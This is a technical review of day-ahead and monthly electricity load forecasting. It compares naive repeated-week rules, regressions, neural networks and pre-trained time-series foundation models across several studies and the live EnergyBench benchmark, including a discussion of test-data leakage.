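The LSTM's error was 47 percent lower in New England and 45 percent lower in PJM than that of the vanilla regression, energy forecasters' favourite baseline. Most of the advantage in New England comes from using past load as an input. When the boosted trees received past load, their error there fell from 3.33 to 1.94 percent, almost to the LSTM's level. In PJM, they did slightly better than the LSTM. A regression without recent load is a weak baseline for a day-ahead forecast, even if it models the weather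 carefully.

Nikseresht's own model contains no neural network. It starts with a regression on calendar variables and temperature, including a weighted average of past temperatures. Boosted trees correct that forecast, and a statistical model then adjusts it using the errors of the previous two weeks. Leaving out this last step raised the MAPE from 1.53 to 2.36 percent in four of the New England test years. The full model beat every network on average over both test periods, although the LSTM had a lower error than the full model in PJM in 2019.

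Past temperatures also matter. For heating in New England, the fitted model gave 74 percent of the weight to the last day but still gave 8.6 percent to temperatures more than a week old. Leaving out earlier temperatures raised the error by 37 percent over the same four years. As in the Portuguese temperature test, all methods used observed rather than forecast temperatures.

One published model, which adapts continuously to new data, did have a higher MAPE than the vanilla regression in both regions, at 4.72 percent in New England and 5.45 percent in PJM. Nikseresht did not test a repeated-week forecast, so it is unknown whether either model would have beaten one.

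### All three methods in one university building

Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026) supply the missing comparison in *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*, though only for one teaching building in Delft. They tested the weekly rule, a weather regression and an LSTM on the same 57 days in February and March 2024. They retrained the regression and the LSTM every day on the preceding 365 days.

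| Method | MAE (kWh) | RMSE (kWh) | Relative MAE, all days | Relative MAE, workdays | Relative MAE, weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly rule | 35.27 | 53.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 30.84 | 46.22 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Ridge regression | 27.18 | 37.87 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost | 22.45 | 31.11 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Its inputs included observed weather, the calendar, opening hours, and the load one day and one week earlier. The LSTM received only past load, so it had no input identifying the 11 holidays among the 57 days, when the building was largely empty. The regression also had lower error on workdays, when missing calendar data matters less. Correcting the LSTM's forecasts with a ridge regression on the weather and calendar lowered its error only to 30.07 kWh.

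In some ways this regression is cruder than the vanilla model. It treats the effect of temperature as linear and has no separate daily profile for each weekday. It compensates by using past load, which the vanilla model omits.

The LSTM was 13 percent better than the weekly seasonal naive forecast but 13 percent worse than the regression. If the researchers had left out the regression, they could have reported only the improvement. This is the strongest argument against using a seasonal naive forecast as the only baseline, although 57 days of data from one building aren't enough to show how LSTMs and regressions compare elsewhere.

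### Monthly demand in 35 European countries

Monthly forecasts are used for tasks such as planning maintenance and negotiating supply contracts. Monthly totals don't show the weekly cycle, so the seasonal naive baseline repeats demand from the same month a year earlier. In *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting*, Oreshkin, Dudek and colleagues (2021) forecast all twelve months of 2014 at once for 35 European countries, using only past demand.

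The study compared N-BEATS with ten baselines. Two were classical statistical methods: ARIMA and exponential smoothing (ETS) with a trend and a yearly pattern. Four hybrids used ETS to forecast the level and spread of the year's demand, and similar past patterns to forecast its shape. A fifth hybrid combined ETS with a modified LSTM. The other three were a plain LSTM, an MLP and ANFIS, a network that learns fuzzy rules.

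| Method | MAPE (%) | Median percentage error | RMSE (GWh) | MAPE relative to ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 3.78 | 2.55 | 310 | 0.75 |
| Nadaraya–Watson + ETS | 4.37 | 2.68 | 321 | 0.87 |
| General regression network + ETS | 4.38 | 2.64 | 325 | 0.87 |
| Fuzzy neighbourhood + ETS | 4.40 | 2.64 | 322 | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbours + ETS | 4.47 | 2.71 | 328 | 0.89 |
| LSTM + ETS | 4.48 | 2.74 | 347 | 0.89 |
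| ETS | 5.05 | 3.50 | 375 | 1.00 |
| MLP | 5.27 | 2.97 | 379 | 1.04 |
| ARIMA | 5.65 | 3.32 | 463 | 1.12 |
| LSTM | 6.11 | 3.73 | 432 | 1.21 |
| ANFIS | 6.18 | 3.56 | 489 | 1.22 |

N-BEATS had a MAPE 25 percent lower than that of ETS, the better classical method. Compared with the best hybrid, its MAPE was 14 percent lower, but its RMSE and median error were only about 3 percent lower. Its forecasts for a typical month were therefore hardly more accurate than the hybrid's, and most of the gain came from avoiding large percentage errors. The plain LSTM and MLP, which are also neural networks, had higher MAPEs than ETS.

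The set-up helped N-BEATS in several ways. Each forecast combined 64 networks trained on all 35 countries together, while almost all the baselines used one country at a time. Oreshkin and colleagues also trained N-BEATS on a version of the MAPE, the main score. When they trained it on an ordinary quantile error instead, its MAPE was 4.01 percent, still lower than any baseline's. They found every difference in MAPE statistically significant, but their test treats 420 monthly errors from a single year as independent. Neighbouring countries share weather, so a mild winter can push many of those errors in the same direction.

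The study's ten baselines don't include the simplest one, the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month of the previous year. The tuned N-BEATS received exactly twelve months of input, and those twelve values are the seasonal naive forecast for the next twelve months. Oreshkin and colleagues call a MAPE below 4 percent a major achievement, but without the seasonal naive error it's hard to tell how difficult these series were to forecast.

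### Why forecasters still need the naive rule

The weekly rule needs no weather data or fitting, so researchers who use the same load data, test days and lag get the same baseline error. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) calls the seasonal naive forecast the "most straightforward yet effective baseline". Only the daily version depends on the forecast deadline, which is 14:00 in that study.

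A regression leaves far more choices to the researcher. The organisers of the 2012 competition chose one weather station per zone and averaged four years of temperatures. The 2016 lasso study averaged 25 stations and fitted the vanilla model to the latest 24 months. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) uses three variations of the model as benchmarks. All of these baselines are called vanilla, but a network that beats one might lose to another. A researcher can also weaken the baseline by accident, by choosing a badly placed weather station or using too little training data.

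The rule recovers quickly after a shift in demand, which would have helped during the pandemic. Nikseresht's method detected a drop of 3.89 GW in PJM's load, about 4 percent of the average, on 9 March 2020 and a recovery on 2 June. A vanilla regression refitted each January would have overestimated load by most of that amount through the spring.

The seasonal naive baseline is most useful for exposing broken models. A regression with a MAPE of 37,000 percent is obviously broken, but less extreme failures, such as that of the TFT with faulty weather data in Erbil, need a baseline to reveal them. If a network does worse than a forecast that repeats the previous week, that is a reason to look for a fault in the data or the training. Beating the baseline is weak evidence that the network is worth using. Judging that requires a comparison with a regression that includes recent load or, for a national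 grid, with the grid operator's forecast.

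## Pre-trained forecasting models on stored demand data

Most of the networks discussed so far had to train on the load they would forecast. That takes months of data and can fail when a season is missing, as it did for the London communities. Developers train a foundation model once, on a large collection of time series. It can then forecast the load of a building or a grid straight away from recent data. Chronos-2 worked this way in Erbil, where it was the most accurate model for next-day load.

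*BuildingsBench* (Emami, Sahu and Graf, 2023) was an early test of pre-trained models for electricity forecasting. The researchers trained transformers on the simulated hourly loads of about 900,000 American buildings and applied them, with no further training, to more than 1,900 real ones. The main baseline averaged the load at the same hour over recent days. The best transformer had a lower error than this baseline in commercial buildings but a higher error in homes, possibly because office schedules are easier to simulate than household habits. Later models trained on a wider range of series did better in homes. In the German and British household test, the best of them had an error 15 percent below that of a seven-day mean.

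### How Chronos-2 forecasts an unfamiliar series

Chronos-2 has about 120 million weights, none of them specific to a particular grid or home. Its only information about a new series is the history it receives as input, which can be up to 8,192 values, or about eleven months of hourly load.

It first removes the units. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of that history, each load $y_t$ becomes

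$$z_t = \operatorname{arcsinh}\left(\frac{y_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

For a grid with a mean load of 5,000 MW and a standard deviation of 800 MW, a load of 6,600 MW becomes 1.44 and a faulty reading of 13,000 MW becomes 3.00. The faulty reading is originally five times as far from the mean as the other load, but only about twice as far after this step. The step also gives household and national loads similar ranges, so one set of weights can process both.

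The model then cuts the series into patches, short runs of consecutive values, and turns each patch into a vector. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related pair of models, t0-alpha and t0-beta, that use patches of 32 values. Eleven months of hourly load then make 256 patches, so attention compares about 65,000 pairs of patches instead of 67 million pairs of hours. Each patch also carries a marker for missing values, so gaps in the meter data do not need filling first.

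The hours to be forecast are extra patches with the load left blank. If covariates are available for those hours, such as tomorrow's forecast temperature, they form a parallel row of patches with no blanks. The model alternates between two kinds of attention layer. The first works across time, so tomorrow's blank patch can use information from the same hours last week. The second works across rows, so the load at each point in time can use the temperature at that point. If the history shows load rising whenever the temperature falls, the model can apply that relationship to tomorrow's forecast of 2 °C, even though it wasn't trained on data from this grid.

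For each hour, the model outputs 21 quantiles, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, which are converted back into megawatts by inverting the scaling formula. Researchers usually take the median as the point forecast. In training, the model forecasts the rest of a series from its first part, with the same quantile error as the TFT. The quantiles are not always reliable. On twelve varied forecasting tasks, the range between Chronos-2's 10th and 90th percentiles contained 74 percent of the outcomes instead of 80 percent.

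Much of the training data is artificial. Unaltered real series made up at most 12 percent of t0-alpha's training examples, and the rest were mixtures of real series or came from random generators. Some generators build a target series from known causes, such as a closure that lowers the level or a covariate that acts after a delay, and add decoy covariates with no effect. Training t0-alpha took 28 hours on four graphics processors.

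GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, gives a rough idea of how well these models forecast in general. It has 97 tasks from energy, transport, sales and other areas, and divides each model's MASE by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the same task, so a score below 1 means a smaller error than the baseline. In the results that Meyer, Sole and colleagues list, TimesFM-3.0 leads with 0.67 and Chronos-2 has 0.70. These scores average over many kinds of data, including data from restaurants and web servers, so they don't show how the models do on electricity load alone.

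### Victoria in 2014 and 2024

The t0 paper includes a more specific test, on hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia. The developers of skforecast, a Python forecasting library, had used this test to compare eight foundation models. Each model forecast every day from 31 October to 30 December 2014, using about three weeks of history. The baseline was the daily seasonal naive forecast.

The training data of several models included the two test months. GIFT-Eval's public pre-training collection, which t0-alpha and many other public models were trained on, includes the 2014 Victorian demand twice, under different names. Meyer, Sole and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the same two months of 2024. Every real series in the collection ends before 2022.

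| Model | MAE 2014 (MW) | MAE 2024, 3 weeks of history | MAE 2024, 11 months of history | Relative error 2014 | Relative error 2024, 3 weeks | Relative error 2024, 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rule | 330.6 | 614.6 | 614.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chronos-2 | – | 348.9 | 324.2 | – | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| t0-beta | – | 368.9 | 334.9 | – | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Chronos-2 (small) | 160.1 | 369.4 | 342.6 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
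| TS-ICL | 139.9 | 358.2 | 365.4 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| t0-alpha | 144.1 | 379.6 | 372.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Nori | 193.3 | 388.6 | – | 0.58 | 0.63 | – |
| TabICL | 210.8 | 463.1 | 394.2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 196.8 | 456.9 | 433.5 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 188.3 | 476.6 | 453.7 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Every model beat the daily rule in both years. But when given three weeks of history, the models had errors in megawatts that were 2 to 2.6 times as large in 2024 as in 2014. Without a baseline for comparison, readers could mistake this increase for proof that the models had memorised the older data.

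The daily rule can't memorise anything. Its error rose by 86 percent because demand changed more from one day to the next in late 2024. Rooftop solar panels are a likely reason, since they lower demand on the grid much more on sunny days than on cloudy ones. The harder test period accounts for most of the increase in the models' errors. The error of t0-alpha grew by a factor of 2.63, which is the product of 1.86 for the harder test period and 1.42 for the rise in its error relative to the daily rule, from 0.44 to 0.62.

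It is tempting to put that remaining factor down to leakage, but a harder period can raise the relative error too. Set the daily rule's mean squared error in 2014 to 1. By 2024 it has grown to $1.86^2 = 3.46$. Suppose that all of the increase comes from new variation, such as cloud, that is independent from day to day and that no model can foresee, with variance $c$. The daily rule suffers from it twice, on the day it forecasts and on the day it repeats, so $2c = 2.46$ and $c = 1.23$. A model suffers from it only once. With a relative error of 0.44, t0-alpha starts from a squared error of 0.19, so its relative error in 2024 should be

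$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 + 1.23}{3.46}} = 0.64$$

The observed value was 0.62. The calculation treats ratios of absolute errors as ratios of RMSEs, which is reasonable when errors are roughly normal. A model that had never seen the 2014 data could have shown the same rise. TabICL's relative error also rose, from 0.64 to 0.75, and TabICL can't have memorised Victorian demand because its developers trained it on synthetic tables.

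None of this rules out leakage. On the 2014 data, t0-alpha's error was 10 percent lower than that of the small Chronos-2. On the 2024 data, with the same amount of history, it was 3 percent higher. This reversal is consistent with leakage, but with two months of data it could also have occurred by chance. A direct test would be to retrain t0-alpha without the two copies of the series and compare both versions on the 2014 data.

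The relative errors also make the models look better in two other ways. First, the models that accept covariates received the temperature measured on the day they were forecasting. TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0, which take no covariates, had two of the three highest errors in 2024 with three weeks of history. Second, the baseline is the daily seasonal naive rule, which is easier to beat than the weekly rule. In Portugal, the weekly rule's error was about two thirds of the daily rule's. If the same held in Victoria, Chronos-2's relative errors of 0.57 and 0.53 would become 0.86 and 0.80 against the weekly rule. Weather in Victoria may change too quickly over a week for that ratio to apply, and the study did not test the weekly rule there, though doing so would have been easy.

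Extending the history from three weeks to eleven months cut the error by 7 percent for Chronos-2 and by 9 percent for t0-beta. The longer history includes the previous summer, so it gave the models data on how demand responds to heat. The forecasts still took little computing time. On the graphics processor of an Apple M4 Pro chip, Chronos-2 made all 62 forecasts in 10.5 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the short history.

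### FETS: national load and homes

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compares six foundation models with XGBoost and random forests on 54 energy datasets, including prices, wind power and car charging. The XGBoost and random forest models were tuned separately for each dataset and trained on its full history. All the models forecast the next 96, 192 or 288 steps, which is one, two or three days for most of the data but 8 to 24 hours for California, which has a value every five minutes. Their weather inputs were archived forecasts that would have been available at the time, which is fairer than using measured temperatures, as was done for Victoria.

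Chronos-2 with covariates had the lowest median error over all 54 datasets, but the results for load were different. The table gives the median RMSE divided by the average load for four large loads (Germany, France, California and the sum of two industrial sites) and seven residential ones.

| Model | Inputs or training | Large loads | Residential loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto-2.0 | past load only | 0.036 | 0.800 |
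| TimesFM | past load only | 0.037 | 0.792 |
| Chronos-2 | past load only | 0.041 | 0.785 |
| FlowState | past load only | 0.050 | 0.775 |
| Chronos-2 | with covariates | 0.038 | 0.791 |
| TiRex-2 | with covariates | 0.058 | 0.795 |
| TimesFM | with covariates | 0.106 | 0.848 |
| XGBoost, all steps at once | trained on each dataset | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| XGBoost, step by step | trained on each dataset | 0.063 | 0.985 |
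| Chronos-2 | further trained on each dataset | 0.140 | 0.786 |

For large loads, Toto-2.0's error was 31 percent lower than that of the better XGBoost version, although Toto-2.0 used no weather or calendar data. Adding covariates slightly reduced Chronos-2's error but nearly tripled that of TimesFM. Further training (fine-tuning) on a single series more than tripled Chronos-2's error. Obermeier and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted or lost part of what it had learned before, and note that its developers advise fine-tuning only on collections of about 100 or more series.

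In homes, the best foundation model and the better XGBoost version were practically tied, at 0.775 and 0.783. FETS has no naive forecast, but its description of the data allows a rough comparison with a flat line at each series' average. The RMSE of such a line equals the series' standard deviation, which for the median residential series is 0.94 times the average load. The best models therefore removed only about a sixth of that error. The comparison is loose because the scores are medians over windows of a few days, while the standard deviation covers the whole record.

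By the same check, the large loads look easy to forecast, because the standard deviation is 0.19 times the average for California and 0.22 for France, several times the models' errors. But repeating the previous week's demand also easily beats a constant forecast on a national grid. In the 27-country test, the MAPE of that method was 4.3 percent for Germany and 7.2 percent for France. Those figures come from 2021 and use another measure, so they can't replace a baseline. They do suggest that TimesFM with covariates, which had an error of 0.106, may be no more accurate than repeating the previous week. Researchers should therefore look for a fault before concluding that weather data doesn't help.

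Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 2,000 steps of history, or three weeks of quarter-hourly data, but in Victoria a longer history still helped the best models.

### Errors "too high" for the Texas grid

Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, judged such models much less favourably. They tested five foundation models on five-minute data from Texas for 2018, without training the models on it. Average errors ranged from 7.7 to 14 percent of the peak value, with the highest for solar power, and they call these errors far too high for practical grid operation. For load in the Texas zones, the errors were 7.8 percent for TimesFM, 8.9 for Moirai, 9.2 for Chronos-Bolt (an older relative of Chronos-2), 9.3 for MOMENT and 12.3 for Tiny Time Mixer.

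These are large errors. If the average load is 60 percent of the peak, an error of 7.8 percent of the peak is 13 percent of the average. But the models received very little history. Za'ter and Hodge set the history to twice the length of the forecast, or less if a model could not take that much. For a day-ahead forecast that is at most two days, so no model received data from the same weekday of the previous week. Tiny Time Mixer, which had the largest error, accepts only 256 values, or 21 hours of five-minute data, so its input did not cover a full day.

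When Meyer, Sole and colleagues cut t0-alpha's history from as many as 8,192 values to 64, its error on hourly series rose by 42 percent. The Texas result is therefore mostly evidence about foundation models given two days of data, and a user would have no reason to limit them that way.

Fine-tuning on all of 2017 reduced TimesFM's load error from 7.8 to 2.8 percent. Trained on the same year, an LSTM had an error of 3.8 percent and a convolutional network 3.6 percent. When trained on only a fifth of the year, about what a new site would have after ten weeks, the LSTM had an error of 9.2 percent, which was worse than TimesFM without fine-tuning.

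The comparison includes no naive forecast or other fixed reference for judging what is "too high". If repeating the previous week misses Texas load by 10 percent of the peak, the untrained TimesFM has a relative error of 0.78 and is already useful. If the miss is only 6 percent, the model's relative error is 1.30 and it is not worth using. Za'ter and Hodge could have calculated the naive forecast's error from their load data.

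### Four foundation models against four trained networks

Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, set up a more even contest. They used five years of hourly load each from New England, California and an anonymous North American utility, kept the last year for testing, and trained DLinear, PatchTST, Informer and TimesNet on the earlier years. TimesNet is a convolutional network that finds the strongest cycles in the input and folds the series along them. These are the day-ahead MAPEs, in percent, when the models know only the past:

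| Model | New England | Utility | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 3.23 | 2.69 | 2.55 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.44 | 2.86 | 2.72 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 2.85 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 3.91 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| TiRex | 4.03 | 3.73 | 3.27 |
| TimesNet | 4.02 | 3.14 | 3.08 |
| PatchTST | 4.20 | 4.21 | 3.44 |
| DLinear | 4.34 | 4.18 | 3.76 |
| Informer | 4.36 | 3.64 | 3.87 |

Without training on any of the three loads, Chronos-2 had an error 9 to 14 percent below that of TimesNet, the best of the trained networks. Fine-tuning reduced the error by about another 6 percent on each load. This contradicts the FETS result, probably because Kaljevic and colleagues fine-tuned with very small steps on more than three years of data.

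The comparison still gave the foundation models an advantage. The trained networks all used one week (168 hours) of history. For the foundation models, the researchers tried lengths from 256 hours up to each model's maximum and kept the one with the lowest error. They do not mention using separate validation data for this choice. DLinear improved greatly with a longer window on the Electricity dataset, so the 168-hour limit may explain part of why it did worse here. The researchers also chose the trained networks' settings on New England alone and reused them elsewhere.

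In a second experiment, the models also received covariates for the day to be forecast. With perfect values, the fine-tuned Chronos-2 reached 1.67 percent in New England, and TimesNet reached 1.91. Kaljevic and colleagues then added random noise. When the noise equaled the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of each covariate, TimesNet beat both the fine-tuned and the untuned Chronos-2 on all three datasets. In California, the untuned Chronos-2 did worse with the noisy covariates than with no future covariates, with a MAPE of 3.25 percent compared with 2.72. Errors in real weather forecasts last for hours and often go in one direction, so independent hourly noise is a crude imitation. The risk is still real, because a model that relies on its temperature input will carry errors in that input into its demand forecast.

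This study has no naive forecast either. It can still rank its eight models, since they all forecast the same hours. But without a naive forecast, there is no way to tell whether DLinear's 3.76 percent error in California is good or a sign of failed training. Errors also can't be compared across the three regions. Chronos-2 has its lowest MAPE in California, perhaps only because Californian load was easier to forecast that year.

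For New England, the grid operator's own day-ahead demand forecast was available as an even better baseline. Chronos-2 had that forecast as an input when it reached its 1.67 percent error. The paper does not report the operator's error, and if it was 1.7 percent, Chronos-2 barely improved on the forecast it was given.

### Test data inside the pre-training data

When a researcher trains a network on data from 2013 to 2019 and tests it on data from 2021, the two periods clearly do not overlap. A foundation model's developers, however, chose its training data long before the test, often from public archives that also supply test data, so an overlap can easily go unnoticed. The Victorian series, for example, appears under two names, and a search for one would miss the copy under the other. Chronos-2 had trained on the early part of the Electricity dataset before Hertel and colleagues tested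 it on the later part. This overlap is less serious, because a network trained on those customers has the same advantage, but it means that Chronos-2 was not forecasting an unfamiliar series.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), who ran the German and British household test, warn in *Time Series Foundation Models* that a model can memorise the effects of shocks that hit many series at once, such as a pandemic. This can affect tests even on series that are not in the collection. Suppose a model is trained on French demand for the whole of 2020 and tested on Belgian demand for that April. The Belgian data are new to it, but its training data already show the effect of a lockdown in those weeks. Checking dataset names would not reveal this, so the test dates have to be later than everything in the training data.

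The studies in this section differ widely in how carefully they address possible overlap between training and test data. Kaljevic and colleagues state briefly that, to the best of their knowledge, none of their three datasets was in the disclosed training data. Za'ter and Hodge note that some of their models had been trained on energy data but do not check whether it overlaps with their Texas data. An overlap would make the weak results without fine-tuning harder to explain.

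Obermeier and colleagues compared every dataset in FETS with each model's published training sources and found no matches. The only related series was Spanish load and price data from 2015 to 2018. They also repeated the accuracy comparison on the datasets least likely to have leaked, including industrial loads and recently published data from low-voltage grids. The foundation models still outperformed XGBoost, with median errors of 0.36 for TiRex-2 and 0.38 for Chronos-2, against 0.46 for XGBoost. Toto-2.0, the best model for large loads, was trained on no public time series at all. This is the strongest evidence so far that memorised test data don't explain the foundation models' results, although developers may have used undisclosed data.

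Another benchmark, fev-bench, adjusts scores for leakage. If developers declare that a model was trained on a test dataset, the benchmark replaces the model's score on that task with Chronos-Bolt's. Developers declared such overlap for t0-alpha on eight of the 100 tasks, some of which use load data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions. Replacing those scores lowered t0-alpha's overall improvement over the seasonal naive forecast from 42.9 to 42.2 percent. The rule relies on developers knowing and disclosing what is in their training data.

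TS-Arena, a platform from the same group as the household test, collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, so a model can't have trained on the load data used to test it.

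## EnergyBench: live forecasts before the European market closes

EnergyBench also scores only forecasts made before the outcome occurs. Unlike most of the tests on stored data, it requires every model to finish before the European day-ahead auction closes, using data that were public half an hour earlier. Genov and colleagues started the benchmark on 2 October 2026 with electricity prices, wind and solar generation, and added load four days later. It covers six bidding zones (areas with a single wholesale price): Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany with Luxembourg, western Denmark and eastern Denmark.

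In the first month, the best forecasts had about 40 to 45 percent less load error than the weekly rule. Several trained models did worse than the rule, including a regression on two years of weather data.

### One day's forecast

For a Thursday forecast, the benchmark's software saves a copy at 11:30 on Wednesday of all the data the models may use. For load, the copy holds the last 28 days in quarter-hours (2,688 values per zone) and the latest forecasts from three weather models, run by the German, American and European weather services. The software averages the weather over six points per zone, weighted by population, and then runs every entry on the same copy. On 4 November, running all entries for all zones took 17 minutes on a small four-core server.

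A forecast counts only if it finishes by noon, and nobody can change it afterwards. Scoring for Thursday, for example, starts at 07:00 on Friday if the operators have published Thursday's load for every quarter-hour. Otherwise the software waits until at least 95 percent of the values are available. Because operators sometimes correct their figures, it keeps checking for two more days and rescores Thursday if a correction exceeds 0.5 percent of the day's energy.

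Entrants submit code instead of forecasts, so all models get the same information and anyone can rerun a forecast from the saved copy. However, entrants cannot use private data, such as a commercial weather forecast.

### What load data exist at 11:30

At 11:30 on Wednesday, the models have load data up to 10:30. The one-hour delay matches *Article 6 Information on total load*, part of an EU regulation on electricity market data, which gives operators one hour after each period to publish the actual load. The models therefore lack data for the last 54 quarter-hours of Wednesday and have to forecast Thursday's load 13.5 to 37.5 hours after their latest data. In the Portuguese test, which started at midnight, the horizon was at most 24 hours.

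This affects the daily rule but not the weekly one. Genov and colleagues define the daily rule as the load in the same quarter-hour one day earlier, but they don't explain what replaces the values after 10:30. Under the general formula in the first section, the forecast for Thursday would use Wednesday's load until 10:30 and Tuesday's load for the rest of the day.

That works in midweek, but the forecasts for the other four days use load from the wrong type of day. Tuesday's forecast uses Sunday's load after 10:30, Saturday's uses load from two working days, Sunday's uses Friday's load after 10:30, and Monday's uses weekend load. If the previous day were complete, three days would be affected. A day-ahead competition on IEEE DataPort avoided most of this because its naive benchmark repeated the most recent complete day of the same type that was available at the time of the forecast.

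The deadline also weakens better methods. In the calculation for Portugal, a forecaster who adds $r$ times yesterday's deviation to the normal weekly profile has an RMSE of $\sqrt{(1-r^2)/2}$ relative to the weekly rule. If the latest complete day is two days before the target, and the correlation fades at a constant rate, $r^2$ takes the place of $r$ and the ratio becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r^4}{2}}$$

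At $r = 0.77$, this raises the relative error from 0.45 to 0.57. The true increase would be smaller, because the forecaster also has the previous day's load up to 10:30. Still, we should not expect a model that halves the weekly rule's error when forecasting from midnight to do the same when forecasting from 11:30.

### Load errors in the first month

As in the first section, EnergyBench divides each model's total absolute error by that of the weekly rule. It does this for each zone, over all days on which both forecasts have a score. Averaging daily ratios instead would let one day on which the rule happened to be almost right dominate the result.

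EnergyBench combines the zones' results with a geometric mean, so halving the error in one zone offsets doubling it in another. Each zone has the same weight, so Belgium counts as much as Germany. Equal weighting suits a comparison of methods, but the German figures are more useful to a trader active mostly in Germany.

The table covers forecasts made up to 2 November. The load figures come from four zones, because the published Danish load data had too many gaps. "Weather" means weather forecasts plus the calendar. LightGBM is the decision-tree model also used in the Erbil study, and TTM stands for Tiny Time Mixer.

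| Forecast | In the load results since | Error relative to the weekly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble (median of six models with weather) | 20 October | 0.546 |
| t0-gamma with weather | 16 October | 0.586 |
| Grid operators' forecasts | 6 October | 0.605 |
| Chronos-2 with weather | 6 October | 0.637 |
| Chronos-2, past load only | 6 October | 0.667 |
| LightGBM on weather, two years | 16 October | 0.685 |
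| Linear regression on past load, two years | mid-October | 0.830 |
| LightGBM on past load, two years | 6 October | 0.886 |
| LightGBM on weather, 28 days | 6 October | 1.026 |
| TTM, past load only | 6 October | 1.255 |
| Linear regression on weather, 28 days | mid-October | 1.372 |
| Linear regression on weather, two years | mid-October | 1.514 |
| Average for the time of day and time of year | 6 October | 1.844 |
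| Daily rule | 6 October | 1.908 |

The daily rule had almost twice the error of the weekly rule. A study that used only the daily rule as a baseline could have reported a 21 percent improvement for the two-year weather regression, even though the regression was 51 percent worse than repeating last week.

The average in the second-to-last row uses loads from 2023 to August 2026, taken at the same time of day and within two weeks of the same date. It fails because it mixes working days with weekends, as the daily rule does, and because it includes no data from the current autumn.

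Small gaps in this table mean little because the entries ran on different days. Some days are harder to forecast for every model, and dividing by the weekly rule's error only partly corrects for that. Across all targets, the relative error of Timestral, a foundation model from Mistral AI, was 0.511 over its first 18 days without weather inputs but 0.443 over the last nine of those days. Comparing models with similar scores requires errors from the same days and zones.

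### Trained models that lost to a repeated week

The regression on two years of weather data is the most surprising failure, since energy forecasters have relied on regressions for decades. It failed largely because it had no data on past load. According to Genov and colleagues, the weather models received only weather and calendar data. A linear regression on past load, trained on the same two years by the same method, had a relative error of 0.830, compared with 1.514 for the weather regression. Boosted trees in New England also improved greatly once they received past load.

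Old data can make the problem worse. If a country's consumption has fallen over two years, a regression that weights all days equally overestimates current load. That may be why the regression did slightly better with 28 days of data than with two years.

The regression's form probably matters as well. A straight line applies one temperature effect all year, although a colder day raises load in winter and may lower it in summer. Because the model adds up the effects of its calendar inputs, it also can't make the gap between Sunday and Monday larger in the morning than in the evening unless it has an input for each hour of the week. The vanilla regression has all 168 of those inputs and a separate temperature curve for each month.

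LightGBM can learn these combinations itself, and with two years of data it had a relative error of 0.685, even without past load as an input. Part of the reason may be that the software retrains the load model every day and gives recent data more weight, so the forecasts follow changes in the level of demand. The weight of each observation halves every 120 days, so data from the previous October counts about an eighth as much as current data.

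With 28 days of data, the same method narrowly lost to the weekly rule, scoring 1.026. Genov and colleagues conclude that four weeks are too short to learn how load responds to the weather. In October, a model trained on mild weeks has no basis for forecasting the first cold one, a problem similar to the missing winter in London. Genov and colleagues chose the short history to match what the foundation models received, and they call it a known handicap.

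These failures don't show in the benchmark's overall ranking, which combines load with price, wind and solar. For those three, last week's value is a poor forecast and weather data help a lot. Of the 40 entries, the 28-day LightGBM ranks 13th overall, the two-year weather regression 15th, and the weekly rule second to last. Someone who picked a load model from this ranking could therefore get a worse forecast than the weekly rule gives.

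### Why weather forecasts barely changed the load errors

Genov and colleagues ran ten foundation models twice on the same days and zones, once with past values only and once with weather and other covariates. These are the changes in error for six of them, in percent:

| Model | Load | Wind | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0-gamma | −13 | −69 | −48 |
| Chronos-2 | −4 | −67 | −48 |
| Timestral | −3 | −72 | −46 |
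| TimesFM 3.0 | −1 | −73 | −51 |
| TiRex-2 | +4 | −69 | −45 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | +31 | −65 | −37 |

Four weeks of past wind output contain almost no information about tomorrow's wind, so wind forecasts depend heavily on a weather forecast. Load forecasts depend on one less because past load already contains the daily and weekly cycles, which make up most of the variation. Past load also reflects yesterday's temperature, which is usually similar to tomorrow's.

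The definition of load also affects how much weather inputs help. They helped much more in the German transmission-grid test, where rooftop solar panels reduce the measured load. The Dutch series in EnergyBench measures gross consumption, including what people use from their own panels, and the Belgian and French operators report load the same way, so clouds affect these figures much less. At midday on a sunny day, the Dutch operator meters a load of about 6 GW, while gross consumption is about 17 GW.

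The season may also have limited the gain, since October requires little air conditioning or heating. The models had only 28 days of history from which to learn how load varies with temperature, less than a third of what Chronos-2 can take at this resolution. The gain could be larger in a cold January, after several cold weeks.

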